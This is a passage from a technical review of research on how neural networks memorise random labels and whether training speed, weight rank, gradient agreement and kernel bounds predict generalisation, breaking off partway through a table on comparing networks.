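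Attri and Guth were surprised that the number of epochs falls even for random labels, since the label of one image carries no information about the label of another. They concluded that arbitrary examples must somehow help one another to be memorised, but did not identify how. The number of updates suggests a simpler explanation. An epoch has 463 updates on the full dataset and only 29 on the smallest subset, so the total number of updates rises about tenfold for random labels while the number of epochs falls. Multiplying the formula by the updates per epoch, $n/108$, gives

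$$\text{updates} = \frac{a\,n}{108} + \frac{b}{108}.$$

The second term is a start-up period of about 700 updates, nearly the same for all three kinds of data. It takes up 24 epochs on the smallest subset but 1.5 on the full dataset. The number of epochs would therefore fall as the dataset grows, even if learning one example didn't help the network learn any other.

A second set of runs also fits this explanation. Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, so that every epoch had about 29 updates. The number of epochs still fell as the dataset grew, for both true and random labels. The step sizes in an epoch add up to the same total as before, about 0.3 on the smallest subset and 4.6 on the full dataset, so larger datasets would still finish the start-up period in fewer epochs. This is only arithmetic on a fitted curve, but an experiment could test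 it by varying the batch size and learning rate separately.

The start-up time cannot explain why Arpit and colleagues found the opposite, since it should have shrunk with their larger datasets too. Their experiment also differed in using a plain network with 4,096 units per layer instead of a convolutional one. Their noise consisted of Gaussian inputs, so the random-pixel runs are a closer match than the random-label runs. They also waited for 100 per cent training accuracy, which makes the result depend on the slowest few examples, and a larger dataset is likely to contain slower ones. That is probably not the full explanation, because Attri and Guth also saw the number of epochs fall at 100 per cent accuracy.

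A more likely reason is how close the network is to the limit of what it can memorise under its training settings. In Attri and Guth's experiments, narrow networks could not memorise the larger random-label subsets within 100 epochs. A network near that limit must take longer as examples are added. Arpit and colleagues' network had roughly 20 million weights, so it was not near any limit judging by a simple count. Still, adding units kept shortening the time to fit noise after it had stopped making much difference on real data. Training settings can also reverse the trend. When Attri and Guth used random pixels and scaled up the batches, the three largest datasets were the only ones the network did not fully memorise in 100 epochs, though some of these runs were unstable.

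Whether noise takes more or fewer epochs to fit in a larger dataset therefore seems to depend on the set-up. But in both papers, noise became slower to fit relative to real data as the dataset grew, and this relative speed is more useful for telling noise from real data.

### Rank and alignment

Several results from 2026 look for the difference in the weights and gradients. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_R$. David Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracks how evenly they are spread by means of the normalised effective rank,

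$$-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

A low value means that a few directions dominate. Yunis also measured alignment between neighbouring layers, which is how closely the strongest output directions of one layer match the directions the next layer responds to most strongly.

In a plain network, the middle layers had a lower effective rank after training on true labels than on random ones. Alignment appeared early with both kinds of label, but lasted only with true labels. Yunis suggests that the shared structure of real classes may explain the lower rank. A convolutional network and a recurrent network (which processes sequences) showed the same pattern more weakly, and the recurrent one never fully fitted its random labels.

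The direction of the rank difference varies by layer. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, used a slightly different definition of effective rank and found the reverse in the input layer of a plain network, where the rank was 0.61 with true labels and 0.47 with random ones. In the first dense layer of a convolutional network, it was 0.691 with true labels and 0.933 with random ones. A low rank can therefore be taken as a sign of generalisation only if one knows which layer it comes from and what is normal there.

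Loftus also tested the tail index, which describes how common very large values are in a layer's spectrum. Across 21 levels of label noise, it accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in test accuracy when each level was predicted from the others. Across 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, all with clean labels, it accounted for only 17 per cent, slightly less than the overall size of the weights did. The tail index is therefore much better at detecting random labels than at ranking networks trained on the same real data.

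Gradients can show memorisation while it is happening. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) computed each example's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights and measured how many directions these gradients spread over. This version of effective rank equals $k$ when the gradients spread evenly over $k$ directions. It rose while networks were memorising wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. The peak was about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60 per cent of the labels were wrong. Of the 100 examples that raised the rank most at its peak, between 69 and 96 per cent had wrong labels, depending on the experiment. In several settings the rise began before test accuracy fell, but Bathula and Joshi located its start only in retrospect, so the timing is less useful so far.

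A measurement taken at only one point in training can also mislead. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) tracks how closely the gradients of individual examples align with the network's weights. On fully random labels, average alignment started near zero, rose sharply as memorisation began and then stayed high. This pattern over training was distinctive, but the average late in the run could suggest good generalisation.

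### Random labels can still teach useful features

A proof by Hartmut Maennel and colleagues probably explains why Morcos and colleagues found early layers equally similar under both kinds of label. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* considers networks with Gaussian inputs and starting weights that have no preferred direction. Because random labels are unrelated to the inputs, the only special directions in the problem are those along which the inputs vary, known as their principal components. On average over training runs, the first-layer weights must then vary along the same directions. Experiments showed close to the same alignment on real photographs, and with true labels too. Maennel and colleagues attribute the alignment under true labels to the fact that a patch of a few pixels carries almost no information about what the whole picture shows.

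Training a network on random labels can make its later training faster. In one experiment, a network was trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, its weights were scaled back to their original size, and it was then trained on 25,000 other images. It fitted these faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, training on random labels first made later training slower, because the later layers had become too specialised and many of their units had stopped responding.

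When the new labels were true, final test accuracy was lower after random-label training in both cases. Maennel and colleagues did not investigate this drop, but it matters for using time to fit as a signal of generalisation, because in the first case the earlier training made the network fit real data faster and generalise worse.

Data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image, changes the result much more. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained networks on random labels with augmentation, then examined the features computed by the main body of the network, without its last few layers. They scored these features by classifying each test image from the true labels of its 20 nearest neighbours among the training images. For a ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) on CIFAR-10,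 accuracy was 76.2 per cent with augmentation, 12.4 per cent without it and 40.6 per cent before any training. Training on true labels without augmentation gave 83.6 per cent.

All the altered copies of a picture keep the same random label. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that there are too many copies for the network to memorise separately, so it has to learn features the copies share, and these also help to tell real classes apart. The last layers then attach the random labels, and the network's outputs on new images are no better than guesses. Training was extremely slow, with no visible progress in the loss or the features for about 3,000 epochs. Ranking networks by time to fit would therefore place these below ordinary random-label networks, even though their features are far better.

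### Networks can generalise better inside than at the output

When only some of the labels are random, the memorising again happens mostly in the later layers. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to half of the training images in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Partway through training, the networks assigned many of these images to their true classes, just as the language models in *Reason to Rote* gave correct answers to sums that had wrong answers in the training data. The image networks later learned the random labels, but their early layers still grouped the images by true class. Returning late layers to their weights from an earlier epoch restored much of the lost test accuracy.

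Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the better answers can be recovered without changing the weights. They grouped a layer's outputs on the training images by corrupted label and found the main directions in which each class's outputs lie. Their probe assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the layer's output for that image. In almost every case with partly random labels, the probe on at least one layer was more accurate on test images than the network itself. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was up to 2.2 times as accurate. The advantage disappeared when all the labels were random.

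A follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), tracked this hidden accuracy through training. It mostly peaked early, at the same time as the network's own test accuracy, and then fell less. The paper also used a simpler, linear probe to rewrite the final layer's weights, which in many cases raised the network's test accuracy without further training. So the network itself can use at least some of what the probes recover once its final layer is changed.

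Not all of this accuracy comes from training, though. The first probe also scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. When many labels were wrong, the probe did better on some early layers of ResNet-18 before training than the network itself did at its best epoch. Much of the accuracy in those layers must come from the images and the probe. The later layers give stronger evidence that a network can learn the true classes and still give wrong answers, so low test accuracy does not show that it learned nothing general.

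### How much a single run can show

The time a network takes to fit its training data means little without a baseline. By Attri and Guth's formula, a network that reaches 95 per cent training accuracy after 35 epochs could have been trained on 3,125 images with true labels or 50,000 with random labels. Effective rank and the critical sample ratio also need a matched run for comparison. Anyone with the training data can produce one by shuffling the labels and training again, though the second run takes longer.

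Disagreement between networks has a natural scale, from identical answers to unrelated ones, so it has less need of a random-label run for comparison. But measuring it requires several networks and some images from outside the training set, because networks that have fitted the same labels all agree on the training images. The extra images need no labels, so they are easier to obtain than a test set, but using them means that disagreement is not strictly a training-time signal. One-epoch difficulty uses only training data, and its baseline is the variation expected from chance. Arpit and colleagues needed 100 short runs to measure it, and random labels on real images still produced more variation than chance would.

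## From 2019: theories linking fast learning to generalisation

By 2017 researchers knew that networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, but no theory explained why. Zhang and colleagues had argued that the reasons training is easy must differ from the reasons networks generalise. Theories published from 2019 onwards suggest that these reasons overlap. They use different mathematics but share the idea that training is fast when learning one example also helps with others, and that a network that learns this way should also do better on unseen examples.

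### What a very wide network learns quickly

A gradient step on one example changes the weights, and so changes the network's outputs on other examples too. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. For $n$ training examples it is an $n \times n$ matrix $H$, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is large when a step that raises the output on example $i$ also raises the output on example $j$. In most networks $H$ changes as the weights do, but in a sufficiently wide network no single weight has to move far, so $H$ stays almost fixed.

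Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out what follows for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained only the hidden layer's weights, using squared error and all the examples at every step. The kernel is then

$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i^\top x_j)\big)}{2\pi},$$

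which depends only on the angle between the two inputs. The labels play no part in it.

Let $y$ be the list of training labels and $u(k)$ the network's outputs on the training examples after $k$ steps, with $u(0)$ close to zero. Each step changes the outputs by

$$u(k+1) - u(k) = -\eta H\,(u(k)-y),$$

so it multiplies the remaining error, $y-u(k)$, by $I-\eta H$. An eigenvector $v_i$ of $H$ is a pattern of values across the training examples that $H$ rescales without otherwise changing, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the scaling factor. Along $v_i$, each step therefore multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. Adding up all the directions gives

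$$\lVert y-u(k)\rVert^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i^\top y)^2 .$$

The network quickly fits the parts of the labels that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and slowly fits the rest.

Suppose there are two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.02, and the step size is 0.5. Each step halves the error in the fast direction but reduces the error in the slow one by only 1 per cent. The true labels and the random labels both have a squared length of 1. The true labels have 0.9 of it in the fast direction and 0.1 in the slow one, while the random labels have 0.5 in each. After 10 steps, the error in the fast direction is almost zero, and the squared error in the slow direction is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ of its original value. The remaining squared error is about 0.08 for the true labels and 0.41 for the random ones.

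How much slower training looks with random labels depends on the error at which one stops. Reaching a squared error of 0.05 takes 35 steps with true labels and 115 with random ones, or 3.3 times as many. Reaching 0.01 takes 115 steps with true labels and 195 with random ones, only 1.7 times as many. Once error remains only in the slow direction, it shrinks at the same rate for both sets of labels. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues saw only a "small constant factor".

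The same eigenvalues determine how far the weights must travel. In a direction with a small eigenvalue the outputs respond weakly to the weights, so changing the outputs by an amount $c$ requires the weights to move by $c/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The squared distance from the starting weights to the final ones is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(v_i^\top y)^2}{\lambda_i} = y^\top H^{-1} y .$$

In the example, this is $0.9/1 + 0.1/0.02 = 5.9$ for the true labels and $0.5/1 + 0.5/0.02 = 25.5$ for the random ones.

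A network whose weights must stay close to their starting values has limited freedom to match arbitrary labels. Arora and colleagues showed that its Rademacher complexity, which measures this freedom, is at most about $B/\sqrt{2n}$ if the weights move no further than $B$. For a loss between 0 and 1 that does not change too abruptly, the expected loss on new data is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

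plus small terms. Labels that lie mostly along large eigenvalues are thus both quick to fit and cheap in distance, which keeps the bound low. In this setting, at least, what speeds up training also helps generalisation.

The bound does not depend on the width of the network. If the labels follow a linear rule, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ stays below a fixed value however many examples there are, so the bound shrinks as the data grow. For random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ averages at least $2n$, because the diagonal entries of $H$ are all one half, and the bound is typically 2 or more. A bound that large guarantees nothing, which is correct because networks can only guess random labels on new examples.

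Arora and colleagues tested the argument on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. True labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread nearly evenly across all of them. Networks were extremely slow to fit labels constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. As the researchers randomised a growing share of the labels, the bound's main term rose almost in step with test error.

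This explains the contrast in question 1 between real and random labels, but it does not make time to fit a reliable measure of generalisation, because the bound gives slow directions more weight than training speed does. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the labels' squared length lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.00001. Leaving that part unfitted would add only 0.001 to the squared error, which would hardly show in a training curve, but that part adds 100 to $y^\top H^{-1}y$. Training is fast here because the labels suit the kernel, and the bound can be computed from the inputs and labels without training the network.

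The theorem also requires the network's width to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that means $10^{21}$ units before counting several other factors. The kernels of practical networks can change a great deal during training, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

### Training speed as evidence for a model

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over its weights, called the prior, and updates it as data arrive. Its marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to the whole dataset before seeing any of it, averaged over the prior. Statisticians use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. Lyle, Schut and colleagues pointed out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) that it also measures a kind of training speed.

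The argument needs only the chain rule of probability. If the dataset $D$ consists of examples $D_1,\dots,D_n$, and $D_{<i}$ stands for those before the $i$-th, then

$$\log P(D) = \log \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i \mid D_{<i}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(D_i\mid D_{<i}).$$

Each term scores how well a model that has learned only from the earlier examples predicts the next one. Reversing the sign turns each score into a loss, and the sum of the losses is the area under the curve of loss against the number of examples seen. A model that predicts well after a few examples has a small area under this curve and a high marginal likelihood. The order of the examples doesn't change the total.

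Suppose one model of the eight labelled strings assumes that the label is either always the first digit or always its opposite, with equal odds. It gives the first label a probability of 1/2. That label shows which rule holds, so the model gives each of the other seven a probability of 1. A second model treats each label as a separate coin toss, so every label has a probability of 1/2. Both models can represent the eight correct labels, but their marginal likelihoods are 1/2 and 1/256. The first model has a loss of 1 bit on the first label and 0 on the rest. The second has a loss of 1 bit on every label, because nothing it learns about one string applies to another.

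The sum measures generalisation because the model predicts each example before learning from it. An ordinary training curve has this property only in the first epoch. From the second epoch on, the network has already trained on every example, so its loss can also fall because it has memorised them.

Lyle and colleagues showed that gradient descent can estimate the Bayesian sum in linear models. Their method draws starting weights from the prior, trains to convergence on the first $i-1$ examples, and scores the trained model on the next one. Under certain assumptions about noise, the trained weights are an exact sample from the updated distribution. The expected total of the scores is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. To find the shortfall, one measures how far each example shifts the distribution over weights, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and adds up the results. Averaging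 the predicted probabilities of several such models before taking the logarithm reduces the shortfall.

The same procedure works for infinitely wide networks if the training is modified. The resulting model is a Gaussian process whose covariance is the neural tangent kernel, which connects it to the work of Arora and colleagues. The only term in its log marginal likelihood that depends on the labels is $-\tfrac12\,y^\top H^{-1}y$. In the two-eigenvalue example, this term is $(25.5-5.9)/2 = 9.8$ higher for the true labels than for the random ones, so the true labels are about 18,000 times as probable under the model.

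For finite networks trained with small batches, the connection is a conjecture. Lyle and colleagues reason that if an update on one batch also lowers the loss on the rest of the training data, the loss will fall quickly and the sum of the losses will be small. They trained several small convolutional networks of different depths and widths on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Averaged over ten runs, the sum of training losses correlated strongly with the test loss. All the networks were trained on the same true labels, so this is evidence on question 2, though Lyle and colleagues call it preliminary.

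Even in the Bayesian case, the model with the highest marginal likelihood does not necessarily make the best predictions after training. Suppose one model loses 10 bits over its first 20 examples and then predicts perfectly, while another loses 0.05 bits on every example. After 100 examples the second has lost 5 bits and has the higher marginal likelihood, but the first predicts the next example better. Summed training losses have the same weakness, since a slow start raises a network's total even if it later overtakes the others.

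Some of the same researchers soon used summed losses in neural architecture search, which looks automatically for good network designs and takes a lot of computation if every candidate has to finish training. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, used estimators of training speed to rank a random selection of designs from NASBench-201, a benchmark for this kind of search. The method suits this task because every candidate can train on the same labels with the same settings, so only relative speeds matter and no random-label baseline is needed. Experiments are needed to determine how reliable such rankings are, and other researchers have tested training speed across thousands of networks.

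### When examples pull in the same direction

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) began with decision trees, which, like deep networks, can memorise random labels yet generalise on real ones. A tree-building algorithm groups similar examples where it can, and gives an example its own leaf where it can't. Chatterjee proposed that gradient descent does something similar. Each step follows the average of the examples' gradients, which is largest in the directions where they agree, so the weights change most in ways that help many examples at once. These changes would still happen if any one example were missing, which makes them stable in roughly the sense of Hardt and colleagues. Stable changes should also help with new examples.

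*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with a linear model that has six weights. Each of four training examples has its own input feature. In the "real" dataset, the examples also share a feature that always matches the label. In the "random" dataset, they share no such feature. On the real data, all four examples contribute to the gradient for the shared weight, but only one contributes to the gradient for each individual weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. When the model has fitted the data, the shared weight is 0.8 and each individual weight is 0.2. On a new example with the shared feature, the output is 80 per cent of the correct value. On the random data, the model fits the four training examples just as well, but its output on a new example is zero.

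To measure agreement in real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski compare two reductions in loss. One comes from a small step along the average gradient. The other is what would happen if every example could take a separate step along its own gradient. With $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ and $m$ for the number of examples measured, the ratio of the two is

$$\alpha = \frac{\left\lVert \frac1m\sum_i g_i\right\rVert^2}{\frac1m\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

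The value of $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by $m$ gives roughly the number of examples that each example helps, counting itself. This product is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles to each other and $m$ if they are identical. In the linear model, $m\alpha$ is 2.5 for the real dataset and 1 for the random one.

Gradient agreement is closely related to the neural tangent kernel. With squared error, the dot product of two examples' gradients is their kernel entry multiplied by the two errors. If the kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.02 is for two training examples and has equal diagonal entries, $m\alpha$ starts at 1.77 for the true labels and at exactly 1 for the random ones. But $\alpha$ does not require a fixed kernel, so researchers can measure it in a network of any width.

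Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on a version with Gaussian noise in place of the photographs. They measured agreement on samples of 50,000 examples. On the photographs, $m\alpha$ rose from about 1 to a peak of about 40, stayed near 20 while most of the learning happened, and then fell back to about 1. On noise, it usually stayed below 5.

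AlexNet's result was less clear-cut. Its agreement on noise reached 40, the same as ResNet-50's peak on real photographs, but its own peak on photographs was more than twice as high and came earlier. The contrast was clearer layer by layer. In the first layer, $m\alpha$ stayed near 1 on noise, while in the last, fully connected layers it was similar for noise and photographs. An average over the whole network can therefore hide which layer is memorising.

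Agreement also rises and then falls when networks train on random labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski found this pattern across several networks with both real and random data, and attribute it to optimisation rather than generalisation. Agreement falls because examples that the network has fitted no longer have much of a gradient. The rise is harder to explain, but in the first few steps, training on one example can reduce the loss on thousands of others even when the data are random, because the starting weights are badly chosen for all of them. High agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that a network will generalise.

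The same paper proves a bound on the generalisation gap that extends the stability argument of Hardt and colleagues. The bound depends on agreement through a factor of $\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$ at each step. With $m\alpha = 40$ and 50,000 examples, $\alpha$ is only 0.0008, and the factor is 0.04 per cent smaller than with no agreement. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

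### Removing what few examples share

The better evidence comes from changing gradient descent itself. If memorisation depends on directions that few examples support, suppressing those directions should prevent it. For each weight, Chatterjee capped the most extreme values among the 100 gradients in each batch. On MNIST with partly random labels, capping more than one value at each end kept training accuracy from rising above the share of labels that were correct. With a quarter of the labels random, for example, that share is 77.5 per cent, because a tenth of the random ones are right by chance. Heavier capping slowed overfitting further, but training accuracy then peaked and declined.

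For ImageNet, Chatterjee and Zielinski used a method that needed less computation. They computed the average gradient on each of three small batches, then took the median of the three values for each weight instead of the mean. When all the images were noise, ordinary training memorised them, but the median method learned nothing. When half were noise, the median method learned only the real half, while ordinary training fitted both.

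With half the images replaced by noise, the median method also reduced the generalisation gap from 77 percentage points to 26. Most of that reduction came from lower training accuracy. Ordinary training reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data, so its test accuracy was about 23 per cent. The median method reached just under 50 per cent on the training data, so its test accuracy was at most 24 per cent. Preventing the network from memorising noise therefore hardly improved its predictions. On the unaltered photographs, the gap fell from 47.2 to 43.3 points with almost no loss of training accuracy, so test accuracy could have improved by up to 4 points.

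These experiments are good evidence that memorisation depends on weakly supported directions, but they don't show that everything learned in such directions is useless. Feldman argues that a rare but valid example can be worth memorising, and few other examples would share its gradient.

Gradient agreement also helps to explain why networks find some examples reliably easier than others, as Arpit and colleagues had observed. Chatterjee and Zielinski built an easy dataset from ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 learns early and a hard one from those it learns late. The easy set had higher gradient agreement and a smaller generalisation gap. When a network had to fit just one photograph, the number of steps it needed did not differ significantly between the two sets. This suggests that the easy photographs are easy because of what they have in common with others. A network trained on the hard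 set classified only 17 per cent of new easy photographs correctly, compared with 71 per cent for one trained on the easy set, so the hard set isn't simply a more demanding version of the easy one.

### Comparing gradients with the weights

Agreement between examples is expensive to track and produces a single number for the whole dataset. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* compares each example's gradient with the network's current weights instead. An example's score $\gamma_i$ is the cosine of the angle between its downhill gradient and the weights, using only the last layer. The measure for an epoch is

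$$\mathrm{GWA} = \frac{\text{mean of the } \gamma_i}{\text{excess kurtosis of the } \gamma_i + 1.2},$$

where excess kurtosis is high if a few examples have extreme scores.

The paper tested this as an early-stopping rule, keeping the network from the epoch with the highest value after a warm-up period, and compared it with early stopping on held-out training data. These are the average test accuracies over three runs, in per cent, for a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt).

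| Network and data | 10% held out | 1% held out | Alignment, none held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.57 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.25 |

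Alignment did about as well as holding out data, which is useful when labelled data are scarce. Computing it added 2.5 seconds to an epoch on ImageNet, while evaluating a 1 per cent validation set added 16. But holding out 1 per cent gave better results in four of the six rows, and many of the differences are no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The networks in the last column also had more training data, which may account for part of their advantage over those in the first.

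Peak alignment correlated strongly with final test accuracy across both kinds of network. But much of the variation in accuracy arose because the runs had different proportions of wrong labels. A measure can detect wrong labels yet fail to rank networks trained on the same correct ones, as Loftus's tail index did. The scores of individual examples may be more useful, since almost all the pictured examples with negative scores in the noisy version of CIFAR-10 had wrong labels.

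Fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one dataset continues training on another, required a different rule because alignment started high and dipped before rising again. The new rule finds the lowest point first, then the maximum after it. Its results came within 0.1 points of those from the 1 per cent validation set on three datasets. Someone using alignment in a new setting would still need some held-out data to learn whether the rule needs changing again. So far the tests cover only image classification.

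The theory behind the measure also has a gap. It relies on a result that the gradients and the weights come to point in the same direction when a network can classify its training data perfectly. Networks can often fit random labels perfectly too, which is probably why average alignment stayed high after networks had memorised them.

### Which training directions can affect new predictions

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, extended the kernel argument to networks whose kernel changes during training. They followed the errors on all the training examples throughout a run, and divided the possible patterns of error into a signal channel, along which training reduced the loss, and a reservoir, along which it did not.

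The central result is that errors in the reservoir cannot affect predictions on new data. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients of the training outputs with respect to the weights, so that the kernel is $JJ^\top$. An error pattern $h$ reduces the loss at a rate of $h^\top JJ^\top h = \lVert J^\top h\rVert^2$. If this rate is zero throughout training, so is $J^\top h$, which is the contribution of $h$ to the weight update. An error that never moves the weights cannot change the output on any input. The argument does not require the network to be wide or the kernel to stay fixed.

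This is less helpful for networks that fit their training data perfectly. With squared error, a pattern in the reservoir keeps its full error to the end of training, so a network with zero training error has none of its original error in the reservoir, even if many of its labels were wrong. In the two-eigenvalue example, the slow direction is close to being in the reservoir after 10 steps, when it still has 82 per cent of its squared error, but not after several hundred. A weaker version of the result, which applies best to networks whose training stops before they have memorised everything, limits the effect of directions in which the loss fell only slightly.

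Inside the signal channel, Litman and Guo rely on the randomness of small batches. A pattern that holds in the whole population pushes test predictions the same way at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to training time $T$. Random variation between batches pushes them back and forth, so its effect grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. A wrong label in the training set is harder to handle because it pushes the same way in every epoch. The theory limits this push to about $1/\sqrt n$ of the push from a real pattern, but this assumes that replacing a couple of examples would barely change the relevant gradients, which is most doubtful in networks that memorise.

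For squared error, Litman and Guo also prove that a fixed matrix converts the change in training outputs over a run into the change in test outputs. In their experiment, the predicted test changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones, even though the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size. But computing the matrix requires the gradients of the test outputs throughout training. Once training ends, one could run the network on the test inputs instead, and neither method shows whether the network's answers are right.

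The theory's practical product is a rule for deciding which weights to update. For each weight, let $\mu$ be the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradients in a batch of $b$ examples. The rule updates the weight only if

$$\mu^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}.$$

Litman and Guo derive this condition by treating each example in the batch as a test point for a step taken on the others. It is equivalent to Chatterjee and Zielinski's $m\alpha$ exceeding 1 for that weight, which means that the examples help one another on average.

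A softened version of the rule improved training in three small experiments. A transformer learning division in modular arithmetic reached 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. A small language model learning from human preferences, 30 per cent of which had been deliberately reversed, agreed with correct preferences 64.1 per cent of the time instead of 56.6. A network solving a physics equation from noisy starting data reached a set level of error in 2.4 times fewer steps. These results are better than the median method's on noisy ImageNet, because the networks improved on the data that matter as well as doing worse on the noise.

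### The dispute over a theory of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that results about training are starting to form a general theory, which they propose calling "learning mechanics". They point to solvable idealised models, limits such as infinite width, simple laws for quantities such as the loss, theories of how to choose training settings, and behaviour common to many different networks. The theory would describe averages and other coarse statistics of training, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute.

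LawrenceC replied in *Quick Paper Review* that the paper makes a stronger case that some theory exists than that the theory is broad or useful. In LawrenceC's view, this research has so far been useful mainly for producing more research that explains known phenomena. The exception is a set of rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as networks grow, but even these can be found by experiment or from toy models. LawrenceC recommended some work on very wide networks when softening an earlier verdict on the field, and that work belongs to the same tradition as the work of Arora and colleagues.

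Both sides can cite the theories of fast learning. Arora and colleagues' formula is the kind of law that Simon and colleagues want, because it predicts the loss at every step, but it applies only to networks far wider than anyone trains. Gradient agreement can be measured in ordinary networks, but its bound is too loose to predict anything. Litman and Guo's update rule is a reasonable answer to the complaint that theory only explains what people already knew, though it needs testing on larger models.

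A reader of the review thought the failure of sophisticated theory to explain large language models suggested that a theory of data was missing. LawrenceC thought the random-label experiments had already shown that a theory must take into account what the network is learning. The kernel bound does this through the labels, and gradient agreement does it through the examples' gradients.

LawrenceC's other objection is that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit that network rigorously. Simon and colleagues expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, whose goal is to recover such algorithms from a network's weights and activations. The two positions are compatible on this point, because a theory of coarse statistics could answer questions 1 and 2 and still leave question 3 open.

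## From 2019: large comparisons of networks trained on real labels

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared thousands of image classifiers and found that, on average, networks that took more steps to reach a low training loss tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The theories in the last section suggest the opposite. If whatever makes training fast also helps a network generalise, then among networks trained on the same real data, those that fit it soonest should usually have the smallest gaps.

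Training speed was a small part of their study, which compared about 40 measures. Most were measures of the final network, and later large comparisons have also concentrated on those. Evidence about final-network measures should be kept separate from evidence about training speed, because a weight norm's failure to predict generalisation doesn't show whether time to fit predicts it.

### Thousands of networks stopped at the same loss

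Jiang and colleagues started from one type of convolutional network and varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent). Three values for each gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, which made more than 10,000 networks in all.

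Each network stopped training when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the examples, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical probability of 99 per cent, and 0.1 to about 90 per cent. If all the networks had trained for the same number of epochs, the faster ones would have fitted the data more closely, and the final training loss alone could have predicted much of the variation in their generalisation gaps. Almost all the networks ended with more than 99 per cent training accuracy, but their gaps still varied widely.

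### Comparing networks two at a time

Kendall's coefficient compares two rankings pair by pair. For $N$ networks, where network $a$ has a value $\mu_a$ on some measure and a generalisation gap $g_a$, it is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_a-\mu_b)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_a-g_b).$$

A pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if that network has the smaller gap. If there are no ties, the measure orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs correctly, so a coefficient of $\tau = 0.5$ means that it orders 75 per cent of them correctly.

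A high coefficient can be misleading if one hyperparameter has a large effect on both the measure and the gap. Here is an invented example with four networks, using the number of steps to fit as the measure.

| Network | Steps to fit | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
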